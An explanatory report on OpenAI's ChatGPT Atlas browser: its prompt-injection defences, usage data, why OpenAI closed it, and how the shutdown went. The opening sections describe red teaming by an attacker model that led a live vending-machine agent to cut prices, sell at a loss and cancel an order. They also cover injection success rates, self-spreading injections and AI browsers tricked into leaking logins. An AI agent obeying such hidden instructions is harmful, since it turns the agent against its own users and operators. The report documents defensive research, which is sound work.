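A test on a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office gave some support to the simulator method used for Atlas. GPT-Red practiced on a simulated version of the machine, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item, order another to sell at a loss and cancel a customer's order. This showed that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live system, so they are worth defending against.

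### How much the newer model improved

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and for this model it did publish success rates. They vary a great deal with the test:

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition | None succeeded |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| Strong attacks and types of task held back from training | The model resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
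| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% succeeded |

The last figure is the least relevant to a browser, though it looks the most impressive, because it covers direct prompt injection, in which the person talking to the model tries to override the developer's rules. Indirect attacks, in which the instructions come from someone else's page or email, were a greater danger to Atlas users, and the other three tests covered those.

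The Decoder put the success rate for stronger attacks at about 3.8% and noted that the risk adds up over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would have roughly even odds of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts, and a 98% chance in 100. Real attempts are not independent, and Wallace and colleagues noted that their test left out the wider safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, so it overstated real attackers' success rate. But many agents can visit the same malicious web page, with almost no extra effort from its author.

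The results for material held back from training were weaker than the near-perfect scores. They suggest that GPT-5.6 learned something general about resisting attacks, but that unfamiliar attacks remained a weakness. Some of the failures may come from grading errors, which, according to the paper, kept some tests from reaching 100%. The paper also states that robustness "remains far from solved".

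OpenAI has since continued to find new problems. In September 2026, it disclosed attacks that spread between agents, which it had seen only in simulation (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*).

### Whether anyone can solve it

In its December post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. It expected to reduce the risk by finding attacks sooner and making them harder to carry out. It wanted people to trust the agent with their browser as they would a capable colleague who knew about security.

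The NCSC had reached a similar view two weeks earlier. David C wrote that prompt injection might never be "totally mitigated" and that people should try to make attacks less likely and less harmful. He went further than OpenAI by advising that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

OpenAI's post was mostly about making the model harder to fool, while David C gave more weight to limits that hold even after an attack succeeds. Atlas had some of these limits. For example, its agent couldn't download files or use saved passwords. But inside a signed-in account, much of the protection depended on the agent recognizing an attack or the user reading a confirmation request carefully.

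Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, shared this concern. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that red teaming could catch obvious failures but would not change the underlying problem until AI systems had clearer boundaries on what they may do and whose instructions they should follow. Automated red teaming with GPT-Red has since found attacks that are far from obvious, but his point about boundaries still holds because a better-trained agent has the same access to the user's accounts.

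George Chalhoub told Nolan that prompt injection could turn a helpful agent into a means of attacking its user. Rami McCarthy of the security company Wiz was more positive about OpenAI's method. He said reinforcement learning could help a defense adapt to new threats, but he too urged caution about agentic browsers.

OpenAI left part of the defense to users. It advised them to use logged-out mode when a task did not require their accounts, check confirmation requests and give the agent specific instructions. It warned against telling the agent to review their emails and "take whatever action is needed", because a broad request makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent. It told business customers to keep regulated, confidential and production data out of Atlas.

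This advice was sensible but hard to reconcile with the long email tasks that OpenAI promoted for the agent two months later. Asking the agent to pick out what a user needs to do is narrower than the request OpenAI had warned about, but the agent must still be signed in while it reads hundreds of messages, any of which could come from a stranger.

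## How much Atlas was used

OpenAI seems never to have published a user count for Atlas. Two days after the launch, Adam Fry, the product lead, declined to give download figures on the technology talk show TBPN. He called the reception "immense" and said the first signs of retention, the share of people who keep using a product after trying it, were positive, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's Adam Fry on ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). In the near term, he wanted to judge Atlas by retention rather than downloads. He expected that getting people to switch browsers would take years, and compared it to rearranging the furniture in their homes.

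OpenAI doesn't appear to have released a retention figure later, and its help page on the closure gives no numbers. By contrast, less than two weeks after launching ChatGPT Work, the company announced that ChatGPT Work and Codex together had passed 10 million weekly users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). Companies tend to publish the numbers they are proud of, so the lack of figures for Atlas hints at modest use, which could mean a hundred thousand people or several million.

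The closest thing to a head count for Atlas is the number of people who used ChatGPT agent, the forerunner of its agent mode. A person with knowledge of the effort told The Information that ChatGPT agent peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch in July 2025, about 11% of ChatGPT's paying users at the time. A few months later it had fewer than one million. OpenAI had hoped that 10% of all weekly ChatGPT users would use it, or 68 million people at the time. The same person said people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. Atlas's agent mode may have had the same problem, but these figures don't cover people who used Atlas for its sidebar or simply as a browser.

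### Why browser statistics could not see Atlas

A browser sends a website a line of text called the user-agent string with each page request, which names the browser and the operating system. Companies that publish browser market shares rely heavily on this string. On launch day, Willison found that Atlas's string was identical to the one from the latest version of Chrome on a Mac. OpenAI probably did this for compatibility, since some websites check for Chrome before they offer all their features.

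Statcounter, the source of the Chrome market share figures that most reports quote, has tracking code on more than a million websites. The company explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that it checked Atlas, Comet and Dia and found that all three identified themselves as Chrome, so it can only count visits from them as Chrome visits.

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare could not separate Atlas from Google Chrome either. Its *Browser Market Share Report for 2025 Q4* relies on the user-agent string and on client hints, a newer set of labels that browsers send, and does not list Atlas. *ChatGPT Atlas vs Perplexity Comet* (Cirlig and Abu Daula, 2025) found two months after the launch that Atlas's client hints also named Chrome.

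Some commentators nevertheless treated the missing data as evidence that few people used these browsers. In a Bloomberg Opinion column carried by the Taipei Times (2025), Dave Lee wrote that Comet, Dia and similar browsers were each below 1% in Statcounter's data and inferred that consumers were not interested. He may have been right, but if the new browsers had been popular, Statcounter's charts would have differed only in showing a higher share for Chrome.

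Hindustan Times' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Atlas* made a similar mistake in July 2026 when it placed Atlas in Statcounter's "other" category, which contradicts Statcounter's explanation. The article contrasted Atlas's failure with the rise in Chrome's share from 66.7% in March to 69.65% in June, though Atlas presumably accounted for a tiny part of that share.

Rankings of websites and mobile apps have a similar limitation. Olivia Moore, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, acknowledged this about her own ranking of AI products and turned to the data company Yipit, which had tracked visits to the browsers' download pages and estimated that under 5% of ChatGPT users had visited Atlas's download page by December 2025. *State of Consumer AI 2025* (Moore and Moore, 2025) concluded that usage was "likely still fairly minimal".

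That is a reasonable guess, but the estimate doesn't establish it. ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, so 5% of them would be at least 40 million visitors. Many would have had Windows computers, on which Atlas did not run, and others would have left without downloading it. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps — 6th Edition* (Moore, 2026) reports that by March 2026, Comet was ahead of other AI browsers in visits to its download page, and that none of them was growing at an accelerating rate.

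### Downloads on company Macs

Cyberhaven, which sells software that tracks and protects companies' data, could count Atlas downloads on the computers it monitored. Its *Browser Agent Security Risk* (2025) covers Atlas's first seven days, October 21 to 27. By the end of that week, at least one employee at 27.7% of the companies had downloaded Atlas, and it had been downloaded on 1.7% of company Macs.

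The percentage of Macs is a much better guide to how many people tried Atlas, because a company with 5,000 Macs counts toward the 27.7% even if only one employee downloaded it. Still, 1.7% of company Macs was a strong start for a week-old browser. In some organizations, downloads reached 10% of the workforce.

Employees downloaded Atlas on 7 of every 1,000 Macs on the first day but on only 1.3 per 1,000 on October 27. About two-fifths of the week's downloads came on launch day. The daily figures look more like a burst of curiosity after a well-publicized launch than the spread at "an unprecedented rate" that Cyberhaven reported. They also don't show how many people opened Atlas a second time, though Cyberhaven's conclusion described the 10% of employees who had downloaded it as "actively using" it.

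Cyberhaven also gave industry figures of 67% for technology, 50% for pharmaceuticals and 40% for finance. These are probably the percentages of companies in each industry with at least one download. Cyberhaven's blog post described them as the percentages of users in each industry who had downloaded Atlas, which is very hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 1.7% of Macs. Elsewhere, Cyberhaven described them as each industry's share of users, but they add up to more than 100%.

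The most striking claim was that Atlas had 62 times as many corporate downloads as Comet. This appears to compare each browser's launch week, because the Comet figure used, about 0.3 downloads per 1,000 computers, matches Cyberhaven's figure for Comet's first week in July 2025. At the time, Perplexity offered Comet only to subscribers paying $200 a month, according to PPC Land. In the week Atlas came out, Comet had 1.7 downloads per 1,000 computers, so Atlas's download rate was about ten times Comet's that week. That ratio is rough because Cyberhaven measured Atlas per 1,000 Macs and may have measured Comet per 1,000 computers of any kind.

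Cyberhaven credited the launch of Atlas with reviving interest in Comet. That may be partly true, but Perplexity had also made Comet free on October 2, less than three weeks before the launch.

Cyberhaven didn't disclose how many companies or Macs it studied. The companies were presumably its customers, and they may not be typical because they worry enough about data leaks to pay for monitoring. Cyberhaven also had a commercial reason to make Atlas seem widespread, since the post advertised its product for protecting data in the browser.

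### Atlas's share of agentic traffic

HUMAN Security, which sells software for detecting bots and fraud on websites, has the best data on Atlas in its last months. It publishes monthly figures on agentic traffic, the visits that AI agents make to websites for users.

Atlas was hard to recognize because it looked like Chrome to websites. In their comparison for HUMAN Security, Cirlig and Abu Daula found small differences. Chrome offers websites a set of Google text-to-speech voices that Atlas lacked. When the agent took over a tab, Atlas also fetched the website's icon for a preview in the side panel, and that request did carry the name "ChatGPT Atlas". HUMAN Security's *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) explains that the company combines such labels with signs in visitors' behavior and, in some cases, information from the agents' makers or websites, but the report gives no error rate.

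The table shows HUMAN Security's figures for the most relevant agents. "Claude" is a Chrome extension from the AI company Anthropic that lets its assistant act in the browser. The second column shows the monthly change in total agentic traffic.

| Month in 2026 | Change in all agentic traffic | Comet | Atlas | Claude | ChatGPT agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Not given | 48.1% | 21.3% | 17.3% | 8.6% | Not listed |
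| May | −4.3% | 47.0% | 20.3% | 18.6% | Nearly 9% | Not listed |
| June | +14.8% | 47.6% | 16.5% | 20.8% | 7.0% | Not listed |
| July | −3.8% | 47.1% | 15.5% | 24.0% | 6.1% | Not listed |
| August | +27% | 40.7% | 4.1% | 22.0% | 19.8% | 7.3% |

Claude passed Atlas in June, when Atlas's share of agent visits fell by about a fifth, from 20.3% to 16.5%. Much of that drop came from growth in other agents' traffic. Total agent visits rose 14.8% that month, so Atlas's own visits fell by only about 7%. Claude's visits rose by about 28%, so it would have passed Atlas even if Atlas's traffic had held steady.

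HUMAN Security directly reported the change in Atlas's volume for two other months, with drops of 9.2% in May and 9% in July. The method used above for June gives a drop of just under 10% for July, so rounding in the published shares makes little difference. From April to July, Atlas lost a little under a quarter of its traffic.

Atlas's traffic declined steadily, beginning before OpenAI announced the closure. The announcement didn't seem to speed up the decline at first. Traffic fell about as much in July as in May, even though more than two-thirds of July came after the announcement.

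These shares measure traffic rather than users. An agent comparing prices can open dozens of pages in a few minutes, so one heavy user can produce more traffic than many people who try it once. It is also unclear how HUMAN Security treated manual browsing in Atlas. The company says its software can tell people from agents, but Cirlig and Abu Daula noted that Atlas sent websites the same information whether a person or the agent was in control.

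HUMAN Security's figures also depend on which websites it measures. In June, 98.6% of the agentic traffic it recorded went to shops, media companies and travel sites. Agents may well prefer such sites, but these businesses also tend to buy protection against bots and fraud. An agent going through hundreds of emails would hardly appear in this data.

HUMAN Security found that roughly 70% to 80% of agents' activity each month involved product and search pages, and only 2% to 3% involved checkout and payment. It did not report these shares for Atlas alone, but if Atlas users were typical, they seldom had the agent finish an order like the one OpenAI demonstrated at launch. The difference between the shares somewhat exaggerates how rare purchases were, because a shopper may look at many products before paying once.

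HUMAN Security said that agents made up about 2% of the online traffic it observed, according to MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster*. Atlas's fifth of that would have been very roughly 0.4% of the traffic the company saw. Like Cyberhaven, HUMAN Security benefits if its customers believe agent visits are growing and need managing, and it advertises a product to manage them at the end of each report.

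### Why Atlas led in downloads and Comet in traffic

Cyberhaven found Atlas far ahead of Comet, while HUMAN Security recorded more than twice as much traffic from Comet as from Atlas in April and three times as much in July. These findings can both be right because the two companies measured different things.

Cyberhaven counted someone who downloaded Atlas on launch day and never opened it again the same as someone who used it all day. HUMAN Security would have recorded almost nothing from the first person and perhaps thousands of visits from the second. A browser with fewer but more active users can therefore easily rank second in downloads and first in traffic.

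The two companies also covered different devices. Cyberhaven measured Atlas on company Macs and thought Atlas's lead came partly from ChatGPT's popularity at work and businesses' existing OpenAI accounts. HUMAN Security recorded website visits from any kind of device, at home or at work. Comet could also gain users on Windows, which Atlas could not.

Timing probably also explains much of the difference. Cyberhaven's data comes from the week when Atlas was in the news, and HUMAN Security's from at least five months later. By then, Comet had been free for months, while OpenAI still limited agent mode to paying users. Yipit's data on visits to download pages also showed Comet ahead by March 2026, so its lead is less likely to result only from which websites HUMAN Security monitors.

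### The shift in August

Atlas accounted for 4.1% of agentic traffic in August, although OpenAI had set August 9 as its last day. After adjusting for that month's 27% growth in total agentic traffic, this was about a third of Atlas's July traffic, even though Atlas should have been available for less than a third of August. Apparently, either people who still used the agent in July kept using it until the end, or it kept working for some of them after the cutoff.

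ChatGPT agent's share had been falling for months, then rose from 6.1% to 19.8%. HUMAN Security suggested that the agent may have absorbed traffic from Atlas, whose browsing functions OpenAI had moved to the ChatGPT desktop app. The timing is consistent with that, but Atlas users alone probably can't account for the increase.

Combined traffic from Atlas and ChatGPT agent rose by about 41% from July to August. If July's total was 100 visits, the two made 21.6 visits that month and 30.4 in August, which was 23.9% of August's total of 127. On this scale, ChatGPT agent gained 19 visits while Atlas lost about 10. Even if every Atlas user had switched to ChatGPT agent and stayed just as active, they would account for only a little over half of its gain. The rest could have come from new users, existing users doing more, or a change in how HUMAN Security labeled the traffic.

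Codex, which can also use a browser, first appeared in the figures in August, with a 7.3% share. Including it brings OpenAI's August traffic to 39.6 visits, about 83% more than in July. This assumes that Codex had no traffic in July, when it was not listed. HUMAN Security's July shares for other agents add up to 98.7%, so Codex could have had at most 1.3%, which would reduce the increase to 73%.

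The error could be larger if HUMAN Security had only just learned to recognize Codex, because traffic it had previously missed would look new. Codex accounts for about nine of the 27 percentage points by which all agentic traffic grew in August. PPC Land noted that ChatGPT agent signs its requests to websites, which makes it easier to identify than a browser posing as Chrome. If the desktop app's requests carry the same signature, better detection may also account for some of the rise.

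HUMAN Security's figures don't track individual users across products, so they can't show how many people left Atlas for a competitor. Comet's share fell by more than six percentage points in August, but its traffic grew by about 10% because total traffic grew so much. Claude's traffic grew by about 16%. Some of that growth may have come from former Atlas users.

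## Why OpenAI ended Atlas

Atlas's traffic was already falling when OpenAI announced the closure, but the company had decided in March 2026 to concentrate on coding tools and business customers and to merge Atlas into a larger desktop app. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a full explanation of why it ended the separate browser. James Sun gave some reasons on X, reporters learned of others from internal meetings and memos, and commentators inferred the rest.

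### From "side quests" to the shutdown

In 2025, OpenAI launched the Atlas browser, the Sora video app, and shopping features in ChatGPT, and took on a hardware project. Altman compared this to betting on a series of startups inside the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026), which summarized two Wall Street Journal reports. Current and former employees told the Journal that OpenAI had lost focus by running so many projects at once, and that managers often moved computing power between teams at short notice.

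In March 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could not miss its moment "because we are distracted by side quests". She wanted the company to get productivity right, especially for businesses. Altman and Mark Chen, the head of research, were reviewing which projects to scale back. Peers, in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*, placed her talk in the week before the first press reports, which seem to have appeared on Monday, March 16. If so, she spoke the same week OpenAI released its March 10 update to Atlas.

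On March 19, OpenAI confirmed that it would combine ChatGPT, Codex and the browser in one desktop "superapp". *OpenAI plans desktop 'superapp' to streamline user experience* (Méndez and Dey, 2026) quoted an internal note in which Simo wrote that OpenAI had spread its efforts "across too many apps and stacks" (the sets of technical components under its products). She said this fragmentation had slowed the company down and lowered quality. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took temporary charge of the product overhaul. Simo added on X that companies go through phases of exploring and refocusing, and that OpenAI should commit more to bets that were starting to work, such as Codex.

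On April 3, Heath reported in *Inside OpenAI's super app plan* (2026) that OpenAI would build the new app on Codex and integrate it with ChatGPT and Atlas. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead for Codex, told Heath that he wanted to bring its agent to ChatGPT's 900 million users without making them learn anything new.

In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, described an "immense sense of urgency" among the hundreds of business customers she had met in her first 90 days (Dresser, 2026, *The next phase of enterprise AI*). TechRadar later summarized her remarks that month as saying that OpenAI would stop pursuing side quests and fragmented interfaces. She also wrote in a leaked memo that the company's main bottleneck was capacity, not demand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products*. A company short of capacity has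 a strong reason to cut products that use computing power without bringing in much business.

The merger plan implied that OpenAI would eventually retire the separate browser, but the company set no date in the spring. On April 13, *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* (Rumage, 2026) still listed Atlas among the company's active side projects. Its list of abandoned projects included Sora, which OpenAI had closed in March, and a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the end of Atlas on July 9, sixteen weeks after confirming the merger. By then, Engadget was describing Simo as a former OpenAI executive.

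### The end of the release notes

In early July 2026, the latest entry in OpenAI's release notes for Atlas was from March 10, nearly four months earlier. The longest previous gap between entries had been four weeks, over the winter holidays.

This is good evidence that OpenAI had stopped adding major features, since it had previously announced changes as small as a new keyboard shortcut. The timing also fits the change of strategy, because OpenAI had little reason to keep improving a separate browser once it had decided to put one inside another app.

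The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI had decided by March 10 to close Atlas. That day's update let people use several ChatGPT accounts in one browser, a feature OpenAI had promised in December, so the team was apparently still working through its earlier plans. OpenAI could also have stopped development in March without deciding how long to keep Atlas running.

OpenAI may have kept releasing small security fixes for Atlas during the four-month gap and stopped listing them. The absence of entries is still a little worrying for a browser built on Chromium, because OpenAI had previously listed even updates that contained only bug fixes. The page was marked as last updated in late June, but it had no new entry for that update.

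### The reasons James Sun gave

In its July announcement, OpenAI wrote that its new browsing features built on what it had learned from Atlas and its users, but it gave no explicit reason for closing the browser. Sun gave reasons when users pressed him on X. According to BGR's paraphrase of his replies, he said the team had found it much harder to get people to change browsers than to build features for the browser they already used. He also said that developing a whole browser didn't make good use of OpenAI's strengths in models and agents or fit its mission of making AI useful to everyone.

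Sun spoke for the browser team, so his account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But he was also publicly defending a decision that had annoyed customers, and BGR's paraphrase includes no supporting figures.

His point about OpenAI's strengths is reasonable. To address complaints that the Atlas agent gave up after a few minutes, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Work, which it said could stay with a project for hours, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026). ChatGPT Work uses technology from Codex, so the improvement came from OpenAI's work on agents and didn't require a separate browser.

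But OpenAI was capable of making a browser. In *Cloud Compute Atlas*, Zvi was not surprised that OpenAI had built one, because it had hired Darin Fisher, a former Chrome engineer, and could build on Chromium. Sun's argument makes more sense as a claim about how the team could best spend its time.

OpenAI's appeal to its mission is less convincing. A browser that ran only on Macs couldn't be useful to everyone, but OpenAI could have partly fixed that by releasing the other versions it had promised.

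Only some of the common explanations for the closure come from OpenAI itself:

| Explanation | What OpenAI said about it |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of getting people to switch browsers | Sun gave it as a reason for the closure |
| Planned merger of several products | OpenAI confirmed the plan in March, and Sun linked the closure to the new features in July |
| Competition from Anthropic | Simo used it to argue for a narrower focus, but her reported remarks do not name Atlas |
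| Too few users | Not a stated reason |
| No Windows or mobile versions | Not a stated reason |
| AI features in Chrome and Edge | Not a stated reason |
| Security risk | Not a stated reason |

### Too few users, and the cost of switching

Many commentators agreed with Sun about switching. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is shutting down its AI browser* (2026) argued that the challenge had been people's habits rather than the technology, and its writer admitted that Chrome was hard to leave. In the month Atlas came out, Dave Lee had predicted in a Bloomberg Opinion column, reprinted in the Taipei Times, that the browser's features had little chance of persuading a meaningful number of Chrome users to switch.

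Importing bookmarks and passwords into Atlas took little effort, but many of its features depended on heavy use, as Zvi pointed out at launch. Browser memories, for example, were of little use until someone had browsed in Atlas for a while. People who tried it for an afternoon therefore had to put up with an unfamiliar browser without getting much of the benefit.

The difficulty of switching can explain why Atlas needed a lot of time, but not why OpenAI became unwilling to give it that time. OpenAI knew from the start that switching would be slow, and Adam Fry said in the first week that it would take years. OpenAI still ended the attempt after less than nine months.

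Low usage might explain why OpenAI lost patience with Atlas. PPC Land (2026) raised this possibility, noting that Atlas never caught up with Comet in agentic traffic while both were measured. MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026) recalled the question OpenAI had designed Atlas around, "What if you could chat with your web browser?", and concluded that the answer was "apparently not all that compelling".

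OpenAI's failure to publish a user count points the same way, as does the earlier drop in the use of ChatGPT agent.

The traffic figures are limited evidence that low usage caused the March decision. HUMAN Security's published monthly shares for Atlas start in April 2026, after OpenAI had announced the merger and apparently stopped adding features. Some people may have left because of that, in which case the decline was partly a result of the decision. Establishing low usage as a cause would require figures from the winter before.

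Second place in agentic traffic was also respectable for a young browser that ran only on Macs and limited its agent to paying users. Lee had expected the agent's price of at least $20 a month to put people off. Altman had said the restriction was only "for now", but it was still in place when OpenAI announced the closure. On the same day, OpenAI made ChatGPT Work available in its new desktop app on every plan, including the free one.

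Low usage is probably part of the explanation, though this is an inference. OpenAI must have known how many people used Atlas and how often they came back, and it would have found a quickly growing browser much harder to retire.

### The missing versions, and the AI in other browsers

When Sun announced the closure, one user replied on X that it "isn't a great look" after OpenAI had promised Windows, iOS and Android versions and never delivered them.

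Atlas was available only for Mac, which limited its audience and could put off even people who owned one. Zvi tried to write his review in Atlas but mostly gave up, partly because he had to use his Mac instead of the Windows computer he preferred. Someone who used a Mac at work and an Android phone couldn't use Atlas as their only browser.

If the missing versions contributed to the closure, however, that still leaves the question of why OpenAI chose not to finish them. The company could make desktop software for Windows, where it released the new ChatGPT app on the same day as the Mac version. The Windows edition of Atlas may have run into technical trouble, or OpenAI may have moved the people working on it to something else. If it moved them, the missing versions were an early sign of the company's changing priorities as well as a reason for Atlas's limited reach.

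BGR noted in July that Chrome and Edge now had built-in AI features, and Tom's Guide saw a wider trend of AI companies adding assistants to software people already used. This would have made switching to Atlas less attractive, since a Chrome user could get help with a web page from Google's Gemini without installing anything.

Google already had a clear advantage when OpenAI launched Atlas. Fortune reported that week that Google had integrated Gemini into Chrome. *OpenAI Launches Atlas Browser, Challenging Google’s Search Dominance* (2025) put Chrome's audience at about 3 billion people, and in it the analyst Daniel Newman pointed out that Google had also embedded AI across Gmail, Docs, Search and Android.

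Chrome's assistant may have improved enough by the summer to change OpenAI's mind, but the company has not mentioned this in its public statements. The strongest evidence is that OpenAI then expanded its own Chrome extension, which Engadget described as a direct competitor to Gemini in Chrome. OpenAI evidently thought it could compete with Google's assistant inside Chrome and no longer needed to win people away from the browser.

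### Pressure from Anthropic

The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser less than a year after launch* (2026) presented the closure as part of an effort to cut side projects and catch up with Anthropic. Accounts from inside the company support this explanation. Simo told employees that Anthropic's success was a "wake-up call", and, according to the Journal, OpenAI's leaders hoped a single app would help them respond.

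Anthropic had pursued fewer kinds of products, concentrating on coding and business customers and staying away from generating images, audio and video. Its coding agent, Claude Code, and its agent for office tasks, Cowork, were popular, and both came in the same desktop app as its chatbot. OpenAI's new app is arranged in much the same way, with ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex side by side.

Accounts differed on how far OpenAI had fallen behind with businesses. Evans (2026) cited customer data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, which suggested that Anthropic was rapidly taking business customers from OpenAI. OpenAI replied that the sample was too small, comparing it to estimating the global lemon market from a child's lemonade stand. Evans also had doubts about the sample, but OpenAI's leaders evidently thought the threat was serious enough to reorganize in response.

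Codex also gave OpenAI a product to reorganize around. By July, more than 5 million people used it every week, over 1 million of them for work other than software development. OpenAI published no such figures for Atlas, and Simo's advice to double down on what was working clearly favored Codex.

Competition with Anthropic explains why OpenAI wanted fewer products, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI considered Atlas one of the side quests. The reported remarks from Simo's talk don't name the browser. Rumage and The Decoder grouped it with the other projects of 2025, while Engadget argued that OpenAI had not concluded Atlas was a distraction, given how much browsing it had put into the new products. Anthropic had a Claude extension for Chrome, so the two companies also competed in browsing.

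Both views can be right about different parts of the product. OpenAI still wanted agents that could use the web, but it had much less reason to maintain a tab bar, a bookmark manager and a Safari password importer. These features take work in any browser and did nothing to win business customers from Anthropic.

### Security risk

The Next Web mentioned in its story on the closure that researchers had recently tricked six AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking users' login details. It cited this as a sign that AI browsers were still risky, without claiming that it was why OpenAI closed Atlas. Readers might still suspect a connection, because OpenAI had admitted that it might never fully solve prompt injection.

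OpenAI is unlikely to have closed Atlas out of fear of hidden instructions, mainly because it gave its agents more access on the day it announced the closure. The agent in Atlas couldn't open other programs or reach files on the Mac. The desktop app that replaced it has a feature called Computer Use, which lets ChatGPT click and type in the user's other programs and move files.

Security could also have mattered as an expense, because OpenAI had to pay for Atlas's security updates for as long as it kept the browser. Ending Atlas may not have saved much, since the browser inside the new app presumably needs regular fixes too, but maintaining one browser is less work than maintaining two.

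### A merger planned since March

The best documented explanation is that OpenAI was consolidating its apps. It announced the plan in March, released the merged app in July and began retiring Atlas the same day. Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) treated the closure as a consequence of the new features. This fits Sun's post, in which he listed the updates and then wrote that "with all these updates" the company would be sunsetting Atlas.

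Even with the merger, OpenAI could have kept Atlas running, at least for a while. It kept its old ChatGPT desktop app alongside the new one, renaming it ChatGPT Classic. A full browser takes more work to keep safe than a chat app, which may be why OpenAI treated them differently.

How OpenAI merged the three products also suggests how it valued them. Existing users of the Codex app got the new desktop app simply by updating, and the new app took its name from ChatGPT. OpenAI used lessons and some functions from Atlas, but it did not build the new app on the browser, even though people already used browsers for much of the work that ChatGPT Work was meant to do.

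OpenAI probably ended Atlas for several of these reasons. Under pressure from Anthropic, it chose in March to build around Codex, its fastest-growing agent. Atlas had probably not won enough regular users to justify an exception, because few people change browsers and OpenAI had not released a version that most people could use. Once the new app and the Chrome extension could do much of what Atlas did, maintaining a separate browser brought little benefit for the work involved. The March decision and Sun's remarks about switching browsers are on record, but the role of low usage is a fairly safe inference.

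### A failed product or a completed experiment

Sun thanked the people who "took a leap of faith on a new browser" and said they had taught OpenAI how agents could help with work on the web. This makes Atlas sound like an experiment that had produced its results. Engadget largely agreed, calling the end of Atlas "more a change in strategy" than a failure. It also agreed with TechCrunch's Rebecca Bellan that OpenAI had come to see the browser as a feature rather than a destination. The Next Web called the closure a bet that people would spend their time with the assistant rather than the browser.

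Evans had described the 2025 projects in similar terms in March, before anyone knew that Atlas would close. He saw them as experiments to find something more durable than a commodity model, which competitors can easily match. By that standard, Atlas might have succeeded if people had grown used to it and reluctant to leave, as they are with Chrome, but there is no sign that many did.

Less sympathetic observers saw Atlas as another abandoned product. One Bluesky user, quoted by Engadget, listed it among "dead" OpenAI projects, along with Sora and adult mode. Tsai's *Sunsetting ChatGPT Atlas* includes the more cynical view that OpenAI and Anthropic release products as "one-off fundraising vehicles" to pay for training the next model. That view is hard to reconcile with the 17 updates OpenAI released for Atlas in under five months, many of which fixed details that investors would probably not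 have noticed.

OpenAI's promises at launch make it less likely that Atlas was a planned experiment. The company told people that versions for other systems were coming soon, encouraged them to make Atlas their default browser and talked about success over several years. It did not describe Atlas as a trial, and seems to have called it an experiment only at the end, after users had moved their bookmarks and passwords into it.

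OpenAI may have learned a lot about agents from Atlas while also finding that few people wanted a new browser. In that case, Atlas failed as a browser but was still useful to the company as research, and whether to call it a failure overall depends mainly on which of these one cares about.

OpenAI's retention figures up to early March would be the best evidence of why it ended Atlas. If a large share of the people who installed Atlas in October still used it every week in February, OpenAI gave up a promising browser for something it wanted more. If most had gone back to Chrome by Christmas, Atlas was failing before the strategy changed, and the merger gave OpenAI a convenient way to end it.

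Internal plans from before the launch would help too, especially any that set a user target or a review date. The date OpenAI stopped work on the Windows version would also help. If work stopped in March, when the release notes also stopped, the change of strategy is the likely cause. If it stopped in December, the company had begun to lose interest in the browser well before Simo's warning about side quests.

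## How the shutdown was carried out and what users had to save

OpenAI gave Atlas users a month's notice. Sun announced the closure on X on July 9 and promised more information "both in-app and via email" over the following days, as quoted in Goodwin's *OpenAI sets Aug. 9 end date for ChatGPT Atlas*. OpenAI's main announcement gave no end date, so users who followed neither Sun nor the technology press depended on those notices.

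OpenAI described a wind-down period of about 30 days (31 by the calendar) on its help page. It still called July 9 the "planned announcement date" there, so it had evidently drafted the page beforehand and not fully revised it. That may explain some of the page's contradictions.

On the same page, OpenAI told users to save anything important before August 9 but did not explicitly say that they might be unable to retrieve it later.

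### What happened on August 9

Sun had called August 9 a target, but OpenAI seems to have kept to it. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum from after the deadline, a user wrote that OpenAI had turned off browsing and agent mode and locked the whole application. People who had missed the date could not access their bookmarks, passwords, open tabs or history, even though Atlas had stored them on their own Macs.

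This is one person's account, but it fits *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, the help page that OpenAI rewrote after the closure. OpenAI told people who could no longer reach their data to contact support before deleting Atlas's files from their Mac, so the data was probably still on the Mac. It also warned that "Recovery is not guaranteed". HUMAN Security's August traffic figures don't settle whether some copies of Atlas worked a little longer.

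### What users could take with them

None of the data in the browser moved to a new one automatically. The options below combine OpenAI's instructions from before and after the cutoff:

| Data | What users could do in time | What happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmarks | Export them as an HTML file | Out of reach in the locked app |
| Open tabs | Bookmark them or copy the addresses | Out of reach in the locked app |
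| Browsing history | Save important pages individually | Out of reach in the locked app |
| Cookies and signed-in sessions | Export them to the ChatGPT desktop app | Users had to sign in to each website again |
| Saved passwords | Export them to the desktop app or as a CSV file | Users had to recover each account through its website |
| Browser memories | OpenAI described no export | OpenAI did not explain what would become of them |
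| ChatGPT conversations | Nothing, because they were in the user's ChatGPT account | They remained available |

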